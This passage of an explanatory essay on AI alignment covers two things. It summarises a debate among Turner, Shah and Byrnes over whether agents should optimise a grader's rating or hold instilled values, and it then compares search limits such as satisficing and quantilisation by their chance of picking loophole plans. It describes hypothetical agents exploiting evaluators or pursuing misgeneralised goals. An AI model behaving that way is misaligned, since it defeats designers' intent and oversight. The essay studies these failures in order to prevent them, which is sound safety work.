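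### Shah's and Byrnes's replies

Shah agrees that an agent can exploit a grader, but asks how the mother gives her son the right values in the first place. She might instead produce a boy who values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he signs up for harder and harder courses and his grades keep falling. Similarly, if a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent for producing them, the agent may come to value pictures. If the trainer rewards thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, the agent may eventually fill the universe with quartz. In either case, the agent would pursue the wrong thing as skilfully as Turner's agent pursues ratings.

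Shah doesn't think considering only a few plans settles the matter either, because something has to generate those few. He also thinks Turner underestimates graders. A grader could examine the reasoning that led to a plan, or even the agent's whole training history, rather than judge the finished plan in isolation, and its developers could improve it as the agent improves. It only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit it. Training an agent to have good values would also require much the same ability to see what the agent was really doing.

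Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. People who love their mothers don't all do so in one exactly correct way, and an agent that lost one of its habits of thinking about diamonds would still mostly make diamonds. Shah accepts this for values with a piece missing, but he worries about a complete and effective value for something else.

Byrnes takes a position between them. He thinks Turner's argument works against a simple grader that never improves, has to score an enormous range of plans and judges them only by their consequences. But he also thinks that, in one sense, every agent follows a grader. People decide what to do by something like a feeling that an idea is good, and it is hard to imagine choosing any other way. A hedonist makes that feeling the goal, and only this kind of agent wants to fool its own evaluation.

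Byrnes adds that, from a programmer's point of view, both designs can go wrong in the same way. The programmer has a particular concept of diamonds in mind, but an agent that follows an external grader pursues whatever the grader counts as diamonds, and an agent with Turner's sort of values pursues whatever the agent itself counts as diamonds. Either agent may arrive at a plan that it would consider brilliant but the programmer would call an exploit. After talking to Byrnes, Turner said that much of their apparent disagreement came from his own unclear writing. He clarified that he objects to agents that mainly optimise a grader's output, not to all agents that contain a grader.

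With this clarification, Turner's argument doesn't count against evaluation functions in general. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, doesn't represent its own scores as something to increase, so nothing directs it to look for flaws in its distance formula. It can still choose an overrated movement, because it picks the one with the best score it finds. Turner does establish that designers who want diamonds shouldn't make approval or a high rating the agent's goal.

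He also identifies a real advantage of the other design. An agent that wants diamonds, unlike one that wants ratings, has a reason to check whether a surprisingly attractive plan rests on a mistake. But it has to check using its own idea of a diamond, and checking won't reveal an error in that idea. Shah's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that instilled values avoid the problem. All of these arguments rest on thought experiments about very capable agents, so they show how each design could fail but not how often it would.

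Byrnes has also suggested a way to set a goal in an evaluation function without writing a formula. Engineers would wait until an AI had learned a concept such as "human flourishing", find the activity that represents it, and edit the learned value function to assign a very high value to thoughts involving the concept. This is similar to Wentworth's proposal, but it edits values instead of a search target. Byrnes considers it a mediocre plan. The engineers might pick out the concept of somebody *saying* "human flourishing", or the concept might split into several as the AI learned more. If they set every other value to zero, the AI might fail to charge its battery, but if they let useful habits acquire value, the AI might end up caring about those habits instead of human flourishing.

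### Does limiting the search help?

In the loophole example, the chosen plan was worth 2.3 on average with 100 plans, about twice as much as with 1,000. Comparing fewer plans can therefore help, but nobody knows in advance what number is best. Gao and colleagues could find it because they had a true standard to compare with, but designers who had such a standard for a real task would use it as the score.

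The agent could also stop at the first plan that is good enough, but how well this works depends on the threshold the designer sets. In the same example, the first plan to score above 2 has a 4% chance of being a loophole. The chance rises to 43% with a threshold of 3 and 97% with a threshold of 4, because plans without loopholes rarely score that high.

Quantilisation is a more careful version that starts from a source of plans people already trust, such as a policy that imitates competent humans. The agent ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top tenth, so no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted source. If one plan in 1,000 is a loophole, the agent chooses a loophole at most 1% of the time, and its plans are worth about 1.7 on average. Picking from the top hundredth raises the average to 2.4 but also raises the maximum risk to 10%.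 Unlike the best-of-n planner, this agent doesn't become more dangerous as its computer gets faster.

Turner asks which source of plans a designer should use and where to set the cut-off. If the source is every possible sequence of actions, even the top tenth may contain few plans that anyone would want. If it is a policy that imitates people, it will rarely suggest anything people wouldn't have done, but a large part of the reason to build a planner is to find better plans. The guarantee also weakens over a long task. An agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk of choosing a loophole, has a 63% chance of choosing at least one.

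If the agent searches only among the options a trusted policy proposes, that policy determines much of what the agent does. The goal is then partly in the policy, where it is as hard to read as in any other reactive policy. Limiting the search this way protects against errors in the evaluation function, but it makes the designer rely more on a component that can't be inspected in the same way. That is worthwhile if the policy has a long record of acceptable behaviour on similar tasks, but not if the task is new.

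For a robot with four routes and a typed list of rooms, the evaluation function is clearly the best place for the goal, because the search is small enough for an engineer to check every score. An agent that can write software, spend money and persuade people has far more plans to choose from than anyone could check. Its designers still benefit from scores they can read and replace, but they need some reason beyond the scores to trust the plans that score highest.
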